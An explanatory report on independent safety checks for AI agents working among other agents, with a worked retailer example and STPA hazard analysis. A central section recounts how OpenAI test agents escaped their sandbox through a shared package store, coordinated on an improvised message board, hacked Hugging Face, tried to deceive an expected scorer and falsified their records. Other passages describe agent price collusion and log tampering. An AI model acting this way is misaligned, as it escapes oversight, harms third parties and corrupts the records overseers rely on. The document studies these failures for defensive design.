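# Independent safety checks for AI agents that work among other agents

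## What an independent safety check is

An independent safety check for an AI agent is a mechanism outside the agent that limits, examines or stops what the agent does, and that keeps working when the agent fails. The idea is much older than AI. Fuel depots and nuclear reactors have one system that runs the process and another that shuts it down when something goes wrong. Whether to do the same for AI has become a practical question because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

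### Agents, principals and delegation

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a given goal by choosing and taking actions through tools. Most agents today are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a web browser or a payment service, and each use of one is a *tool call*. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

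*Delegation* means handing a task, and the authority to carry it out, to an agent, which may pass part of it on to another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that whoever delegates also assigns responsibility, so somebody has to be accountable for the result. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) takes its definition from contract law and lists ways to limit the authority a principal hands over: it may hold only under stated conditions or until a set time, it may be passed down a chain only up to a fixed length, or it may require the consent of several principals.

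Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does the work has different motives from the person who ordered it. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda. More often, the stated objective is incomplete, and the agent satisfies it in a way its designers did not intend. Long chains of delegation make this worse. If each agent carries out any instruction that breaks no hard rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom without anyone questioning it. Such chains can already cross company lines. According to Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents find one another and hand over tasks.

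From here on, this report uses an invented example. A retailer runs 40 purchasing agents around the clock, and they negotiate with its suppliers' agents. Each purchasing agent makes 500 tool calls an hour and may place up to 6 orders an hour, each for up to $5,000. The retailer is the principal of all 40. Each supplier is the principal of its own agents and wants a higher price than the retailer does.

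### What goes wrong between agents

An agent that behaves well alone can still be part of a failure when it interacts with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share an objective but fail to coordinate their actions. Two of the retailer's agents might each notice that a product is running low and each order a full replacement. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two language models, one trained on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, the other on a convention of pulling to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training.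 The experiment was small and used old models (GPT-3.5). Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to reduce such failures, except where there is no time to communicate or communication requires too many resources.

*Conflict* is harder to remove because it comes from agents having different but overlapping objectives, not from a lack of skill. The result could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. A low-stakes example in the same report is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves the user but leaves no tables for anyone else. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution, even the best models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), selling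 agents undercut one another until they sold below unit cost, although a low price is what a helpful seller would offer any single customer. Making each agent faithful to its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict, because obedient agents can produce all of these outcomes.

*Collusion* is cooperation where there should be competition. If the suppliers' agents stop competing and all keep their prices high, the retailer pays more. The agents can do this without any agreement. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of three selling agents would try a higher price, the others quickly followed, and the market price rose step by step. Those agents could talk to each other, but talking may not be necessary. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which agents that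 saw only past prices and market results still reached prices above the competitive level.

The best-known evidence of collusion between pricing algorithms in a real market concerns German petrol stations, which began to adopt such algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found 28% higher margins after adoption in markets with two stations. That software was simpler than a language-model agent, and the collusion is inferred from the margins. The evidence for language-model agents comes from simulations and is mixed. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) simulated five markets with two sellers each, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. Three markets met the study's definition of collusion. In the other two, prices stayed above even the monopoly price, so buyers were no better off. Replacing a colluding agent with a new one did not help either, because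 the new agent opened near the highest price it was allowed to set.

Having more sellers seems to limit collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents instructed to value future profits raised prices 36% above the competitive benchmark, while four raised them 11% and five raised them 3%. Mixing language-model agents with a different type of learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination. So the retailer's exposure to collusion probably depends a good deal on how many suppliers it has for a product and how similar their agents are. Such a market can also perform poorly for reasons other than collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that auctions among language-model agents end up further from the competitive outcome than auctions among people.

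The number of principals also changes what anyone can do about a failure. The retailer can inspect the records of all 40 of its agents and suspend every one of them, but it can do neither with the suppliers' agents. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express in October 2026 that when agents of different companies interact, no single company can see everything that happens, because half of the activity takes place on someone else's system.

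### Limits, gates, monitors and stops

A *check* is any mechanism outside the agent that limits, examines or stops what it does. Instructions in the agent's prompt, such as "never spend more than you need to", may be useful but are not checks, because they work only if the agent follows them.

A *limit* is a fixed bound on an agent's authority, such as how much it may spend, what it may access, how fast it may act or how many further agents it may start. The retailer's payment system could reject every order above $5,000, whatever reason the agent gives. A *gate* allows, blocks or refers an action before it takes effect. When a purchasing agent tries to pay a supplier whose bank details changed that morning, a gate could hold the payment and refer it to an employee. A *monitor* observes behaviour during or after an action and raises an alert, for example when one agent suddenly places most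 of its orders with a single supplier. A *stop* ends or suspends an agent's activity. The retailer's simplest stop would be to cancel the credentials its agents use to log in to the ordering system.

Limits and monitors miss different problems. A limit needs no judgment, so it lets through every bad order that stays under the bound. A monitor can catch behaviour that nobody foresaw, but it prevents nothing unless a person or system acts on the alert. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar point in response to the objection that companies should simply constrain their agents. They argue that constraints assume the designer can predict the failures, so monitoring is for the ones nobody predicted.

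Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a widely used gate called "auto mode". A second AI model, acting as a classifier, examines tool calls before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

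### Why protection is separate from the work

Safety engineers separate the system that does the work from the system that protects against it, and the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London shows why. *Buncefield*, an investigation by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major accident hazards, describes how petrol was flowing into a tank on the evening of 10 December 2005. A gauge measured the level and sent the reading to a control room display and to three alarms, each set to a higher level than the last. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, but the tank kept filling. None of the alarms sounded because all three took their reading from the stuck gauge, and the staff, who relied on the alarms, did not notice the problem.

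The tank had one more protection, a separate switch near the top that should have closed the valves by itself, but it did not work. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. At 05:37 the petrol began to overflow. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

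On paper, the tank had four protections besides an attentive operator: three alarms and a switch. In practice the alarms counted as one, since a single fault silenced them all. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several checks at once. The switch was better designed, with its own sensor and the ability to act on its own. Because it was separate, it could still have prevented overfilling after the alarms failed, but it was poorly maintained and didn't work because it lacked a padlock whose purpose nobody understood. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that the official investigators later recommended that depots prevent overfilling by independent and automatic means, so that safety would not depend on an operator answering an alarm.

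Nuclear regulation makes the same division. *Item A-47*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes control systems that keep pressure and temperature within their prescribed range in normal running, and protection systems that shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling when readings pass the allowable limits. The NRC does not rely on the control systems for safety functions. Its design criteria for plants include one on the protection system's independence and another on its separation from the control systems. Part of the reason is that a control system has to be elaborate enough to keep the plant productive, while a protection system can be simple enough to test thoroughly. An AI agent that negotiates, plans and writes its own messages is an extremely elaborate control system.

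A check is *independent* if the failure it guards against does not also disable it, feed it false information or override it. The Buncefield alarms were not independent of the gauge, because the gauge's failure disabled them. A monitor that reads an agent's activity records is not independent if the agent can edit those records, as some of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to do. A spending limit is not independent if the agent can raise it. Independence is relative to a particular failure. A cap that the retailer's bank enforces would protect against a purchasing agent's bad judgment, but not against an employee typing an extra zero when setting the cap.

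### How closely people can oversee agents

The most obvious independent check is a person, and people can oversee agents in three ways. With *approval of each action*, the agent pauses until someone says yes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this in 15 production systems, most of which ask about every command or outside call. With *supervision*, the agents keep working while a person watches and can pause, restrict or stop them. With *review afterwards*, a person examines the records once the actions have taken effect, which is soon enough to correct a price list but too late to recall a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

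Approval of each action, which sounds like the strictest of these, can fail even when the person is alert, because steps that are harmless one by one can add up to something nobody would have allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that per-action approval cannot show this, and that a full log shows it only to reviewers willing to piece the steps together. The larger problem is that people do not stay alert. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

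Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found problems with user review. It examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and weak review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

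Letting people write their own rules in advance did not solve this problem in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Even with these rules, 148 actions that went beyond the task took effect, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted. A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that an agent has earned trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such a record may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

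People seem to do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. The comparison is imperfect because people may reject a plan over taste rather than safety, but it suggests that they read plans.

In most deployments, agents take too many actions for a person to check each one. Lotfi and Karim observe that a single agent may issue thousands of tool calls while its operator reviews a handful of decisions, and no employee could carefully read 500 tool calls an hour from even one of the retailer's agents. The other two modes, supervision and review afterwards, have the same problem. Supervisors depend on alerts, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day. To review what its agents did in recent incidents, OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of data at a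 reported cost of more than $500,000 a day, and The Indian Express notes that it uses AI to help.

In management research, the *span of control* is the number of subordinates one manager can handle. Tomašev and colleagues want an equivalent figure for agents, the number a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. This number will differ from task to task. An employee might reasonably supervise many agents that reorder printer paper, but far fewer that sign contracts with new suppliers.

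## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the checks that failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and described the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

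The incident can be analysed one check at a time, like the Buncefield explosion. Most of the evidence comes from the company whose checks failed. The main outside source is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators read the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's offices.

### How OpenAI isolated the agents

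The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent ran in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment with its own tools. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the open internet and, as METR explains, separate from one another.

The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package store, using a product called Artifactory, to spare the sandboxes from fetching packages from the internet. Many sandboxes logged in with the same credentials. Artifactory does not separate the activity of different users, so an agent that installed a package could notice that other agents were installing packages too.

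Both kinds of isolation therefore depended on the package store. Agents that found ways to misuse it could leave notes there for one another and send requests through it to the outside world. This was a common-cause failure like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, although harder to foresee because the store was normally used to deliver software. OpenAI now calls for several independent controls for each security objective.

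The network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then got out through the package store. A second shared service, which gives some research runs restricted access to web pages, had also provided a way out in May. The retailer could make a similar mistake with its 40 purchasing agents. If they can all write comments in the same product catalogue, they can communicate through it, even without a messaging tool.

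### The safeguards OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI's customers use its models with several safeguards, none of which were in place for the agents in the July test. Classifiers detect and block dangerous hacking requests. System prompts, which are standing instructions to the model, encourage agents to stay within bounds. In Codex, OpenAI's programming product, a feature called auto-review has a second model examine actions that need elevated permissions and either block risky ones or ask the user. The classifiers and auto-review are gates, but system prompts are not checks because they only instruct the model.

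OpenAI left the classifiers off to measure the most its models could do. A model that refuses hacking tasks gets a low score even if it would be very good at them, and OpenAI uses the scores to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. This is a good reason to run the test without a filter that rejects hacking in general, but a weaker reason to omit a gate on individual actions, which could in principle allow attacks on the assigned target and block all others. Without either check, protection depended on the sandbox and whoever was watching it.

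METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

A cybersecurity tool monitored OpenAI's research environment for signs of intrusion and raised alerts on several occasions. The larger gap was in monitoring the agents' reasoning. Agents built on language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. OpenAI already had monitors for this text, but had concentrated them on the agents its staff used for programming rather than on research runs. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

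### Two months of warnings

The first signs came in May, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. While trying unsuccessfully to get online through the package store, the agent left a file there. On 12 May another agent needed a missing database file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and began to add their own.

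By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information in the notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw both an agent using this improvised message board and cases of disallowed internet access. Staff had therefore observed the two things that made the attack on Hugging Face possible, more than six weeks before it happened.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, the security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

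That advice seems to have wasted the best chance to intervene. The monitor had worked, and the people who received its alert had found the right cause and could have stopped the run. OpenAI does not explain why they advised against stopping it. Perhaps activity that looked like hacking seemed normal during a hacking test. If so, the agents' activity was harder to recognize as a problem than it would have been during ordinary work. OpenAI has since changed its rules for alerts that responders cannot resolve quickly.

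The agents kept their administrator rights for more than a week. Late on 4 July, they used the store so heavily that it became unavailable, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, removed the shared credentials from new runs, closed the known way in and switched to a rebuilt store.

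The responders of 27 June had identified the message board more than a week before the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. But OpenAI writes that the board's existence, and what it meant that agents were communicating, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." The responders' findings apparently never reached the people who could have kept the tests on hold.

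The repair fixed a software flaw but did not change what the agents had learned. The research model had been trained while the message board and the internet route existed, and its agents soon found a new way to exchange notes. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the more serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. OpenAI recalls in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the July attack mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the attack to models resorting to unintended strategies on hard tasks.

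### The attack and its discovery

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board. On 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face login credentials there. Early on 11 July agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face, and by the afternoon they were running commands on its production systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single compromised worker to administrator-level control in several computing clusters.

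None of OpenAI's checks is known to have ended the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. An outside process had probably killed their runs, but METR could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its security team had noticed many simultaneous intrusion attempts, according to the Finnish outlet ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Some were clumsy, but there were so many at once that the team soon ruled out an ordinary human attacker.

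Hugging Face's founder Thomas Wolf said in a talk at Slush in Helsinki, reported by ETN, that the safety restrictions of closed AI models then prevented his company from using them to analyse the attack. It had to use an open model instead, which it could adapt and run itself. The attacking agents had been running without safeguards of the kind that held up Hugging Face's analysis.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert that turned out to be about a different break-in, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on another internal model and regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left in the store.

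On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The two companies made the connection when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's chronology puts its own alert a day before the link to Hugging Face was made, but the company says nothing connected the alert to Hugging Face at the time.

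OpenAI gives exact times for many of these events, so the delays are easy to calculate:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 69 days |
| Staff see disallowed internet access, about 26 May | Agents first extract Hugging Face data, 11 July | about 46 days |
| Alert and advice not to stop the run, 27 June | Agents first extract Hugging Face data, 11 July | 14 days |
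| Agents first extract Hugging Face data, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The last delay is the shortest in the table and fairly quick for a team of people, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container. A full shutdown took much longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that everything running on the research model's family was off, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

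### How the agents came to work together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents after the tests resumed. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 took part in the attack. These counts are estimates because the records were far too long for METR's staff to read, so it had to use AI agents that were not always reliable.

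Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board who took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time.

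Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. Some ExploitGym tasks name a software flaw that cannot be used to complete the task. METR reports that the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI used a different measure and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By that count, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

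The agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Unsolved tasks are difficult and may also be impossible, so the numbers do not separate the effect of difficulty from that of impossibility, but the May incidents also began with agents that lacked something they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a part headed "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". One of the retailer's agents could be in the same position if it were told to buy a discontinued product and had no acceptable way to report failure.

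Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after benchmark material and reference solutions. OpenAI also says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, which read the messages, concluded that their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found an illegitimate way to work out the correct answers. They did not simply submit those answers, because they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

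OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents could have received full marks with the answers they already had, and they attacked another company partly to get past a safeguard that did not exist. Expecting to be checked led these agents to look for ways to deceive the checker rather than to follow the rules.

METR found clear evidence of falsified entries, where the record did not match what the agent had done, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

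OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and it guesses that a model checking for cheating would have read similar transcripts. OpenAI's statement is consistent with METR's finding only if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received. This matters to anyone designing a monitor, because a monitor's independence depends on which record it reads.

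The agents' chains of thought remained a useful record throughout, because the agents showed no sign of trying to manipulate them and wrote openly in them about their plans to deceive the scorer.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It bases this claim on experiments that it ran after the attack and describes in part as preliminary. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the confirmation of claims in OpenAI's report.

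The claim about the classifiers is the easiest to believe. According to OpenAI's evaluations, they would have flagged the models' output in the high-risk ExploitGym tasks. METR thinks they would probably also have blocked many of the actions in the attack, although it did not test this. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so a classifier that flags hacking will also flag the assigned work. OpenAI's result therefore suggests that the test could not have run as designed with the classifiers on. A company that uses agents for security work would need classifiers that can tell an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking another company, and the result doesn't show that these can.

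OpenAI also tried giving its models the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses in its products. Their tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task fell to less than one hundredth of its previous level. This is a large effect, but it changes how the agents behave and does not add a check on them. The risk of an attack also need not fall as much as each agent's tendency to take part. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that took part in July, about seven would still have done so. In July, a single agent set up the main message board and a single agent found the first working credentials, which hundreds of others could then use.

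Auto-review is closest to what this incident called for, because it examines actions one by one. OpenAI ran it on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The technical report doesn't give the size of the set or the rate of false alarms. The actions it missed could matter a good deal, since one success was enough to give every agent on the board new access. But blocking an action early in the sequence might have prevented many of the later ones. A replay of old records can't show whether it would have, or how the agents would have reacted to being blocked, and these agents put a lot of effort into getting around obstacles.

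The fourth claim is about chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI has extended to its research runs since the attack. The company says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were so open in their reasoning. But OpenAI built this version of the system after the attack, when it already knew what to look for. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the security team did not stop the run after receiving a useful alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

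Together, the experiments make it likely that the production safeguards would have detected much of what the agents did. It is much less certain that they would have prevented the attack, and no outsider is known to have tested this. July's failure rates may not apply to a company that uses OpenAI's agents with every safeguard switched on, but the company has no measured rate to use instead.

### Other incidents and later findings

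Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. This makes it hard to blame a single model or package store, though the Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI has found among its own models.

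The number of incidents at OpenAI has grown since then. California alleges in its lawsuit that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time the state sued, and notes that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

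In one of the alleged incidents, on 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had tightened its security. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, far sooner than in July. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

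## Finding out what can go wrong before agents are deployed

Before the retailer can choose limits, gates, monitors and stops, it has to work out what they should prevent, which safety engineers call *hazard analysis*. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method that suits groups of agents particularly well. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for people using it on real projects.

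STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats an accident as a loss of control, in which someone or something gave a command that was wrong in the circumstances, or a correct command did not have its intended effect. Most older methods look instead for parts that might break. Employees, gates and agents all give commands, so STPA can cover them all in one analysis. Its four steps are naming the losses and hazards, drawing who controls whom, listing the commands that could be unsafe, and tracing their causes.

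### Losses, hazards and who controls whom

*Losses* are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The retailer might start by listing wasted money (L1) and sales lost because its shelves are empty (L2). It needs both because a gate that blocked every order would prevent the first loss but cause the second.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. The retailer's hazards could be that it owes money for goods it does not need or will never receive (H1), and that it has too little of a product to last until the next delivery (H2). "An agent misreads the stock level" is a possible cause of either hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who list causes this early tend to overlook others. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, all of which the designers can influence. In STPA, analysts assume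 that conditions in the environment will be as bad as possible. The retailer can't stop a supplier's agent from making a dishonest offer, which is part of that environment, but it can avoid accepting the offer.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who can command whom and what information comes back. At the top of the retailer's diagram, a purchasing manager sets budgets and can suspend agents. Below the manager, an order gate approves, blocks or refers the orders that the 40 agents propose. The ordering system sends approved orders to suppliers. Information returns through stock records, invoices and alerts.

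Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its *process model*. Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the lander extended its legs, the vibration produced a signal that it had touched down, so the computer treated the spacecraft as landed and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Extending the legs was known to cause such false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

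Just drawing the diagram can expose problems. For example, a controller may lack the information it needs, or an alert may go to someone who has no power to act on it. OpenAI had this kind of problem in June, when its responders identified the agents' message board but the leaders who could have kept the tests on hold apparently never heard about it. The diagram shows which commands can be sent, but it doesn't show whether anyone will obey them.

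The diagram is less helpful for finding connections that nobody intended. If OpenAI had drawn its test environment before May, it would probably have shown the package store supplying software to each agent, with no line from one agent to another. For a group of agents, it seems wise to add to the diagram every place where one agent can write something that another can read.

### One command through all the steps

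An *unsafe control action* is a command that creates a hazard in a particular context. This can happen in four ways: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas write that these categories provably cover every way a given command can be unsafe, but analysts can still overlook a command or a context.

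The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's information about it. For example, "The gate approves an order for goods that are already on their way" is a proper entry. The gate's incorrect information about the stock is listed later, among the causes. The table traces the gate's command "approve order" from the hazard to the constraint that would prevent it.

| "Approve order" is | Unsafe control action | Hazard and loss | Possible cause | Constraint |
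|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The gate does not approve an order for goods that are about to run out | H2, L2 | The gate refers the order to an employee at night, when nobody is on duty | Somebody must decide on each referred order before the goods run out |
| Given | The gate approves an order from a fraudulent supplier | H1, L1 | The gate compares bank details with a record that the agent can edit | The gate must use supplier records that purchasing agents cannot change |
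| Given, with every part working as designed | The gate approves an order for goods that another agent has already ordered | H1, L1 | The stock record includes goods only after delivery | The gate must count goods already on order |
| Given too late | The gate approves an order after the shortage has ended | H1, L1 | The order waited in a queue and nothing checked it again | The gate must check the need at the moment of approval |
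| Applied too long | The gate keeps a standing approval for weekly orders after a product stops selling | H1, L1 | Nobody has the job of ending standing approvals | Every standing approval must have an end date |

The third row matters most for a group of agents. Suppose coffee is running low and one agent orders $5,000 worth. The gate confirms that the price is within the limit, the supplier is genuine and the stock is low, then approves the order. Ten minutes later, a second agent sees the same low stock, and its order passes the same tests. If all 40 agents did this before the first delivery arrived, the retailer would owe $200,000 for coffee when it needed $5,000 worth.

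Every agent followed its instructions, the gate applied its rules correctly, and the record accurately showed what was in the warehouse. The problem is how they interact, so even thorough tests of one agent at a time would not reveal it.

Each row gives only one cause, and a real analysis would look for more. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal procedure for this step, partly because newcomers get stuck on it and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise the procedure as four questions, which amount to the following:

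- Could the controller give the unsafe command even with correct information?
- Could it do so because its information is wrong or late?
- Could a correct command fail on the way to its target?
- Could the command arrive but not have the expected effect?

The last two questions cover problems missing from the table, because the gate decides correctly in both cases. The ordering system might lose its connection after sending an approved order and send it again, or a supplier's agent might accept the order and deliver a cheaper substitute.

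A constraint should specify what must be true without choosing a solution too early. The retailer could change the stock record so that the gate counts goods on order, or avoid the problem by making a single agent responsible for each product. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for the case where prevention fails. If duplicate orders do go out, the retailer must notice and cancel them before the supplier ships the goods. Preventive constraints mostly lead to limits and gates, while constraints for when prevention fails mostly lead to monitors and stops.

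Analysts should not cross out an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. The operators of the Buncefield depot could have crossed out "the valve does not close when the tank is full" because they had a switch meant to close it, but the switch did not work because its padlock was missing.

It is less clear how well STPA works when nobody is in charge of the whole system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, used the method to classify the ways people can lose control of AI, but they caution that their work does not yet fully cover systems with several agents or without a single controller. Leveson is more optimistic. In a 2019 white paper included in MIT's list of STPA research, she argues that the method can handle a "system-of-systems", using a complex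 defence system as her example. The retailer can analyse its own side of a negotiation in detail, but it can constrain a supplier's agents only through contracts or by refusing to deal with them.

### What fault trees and failure-mode tables miss

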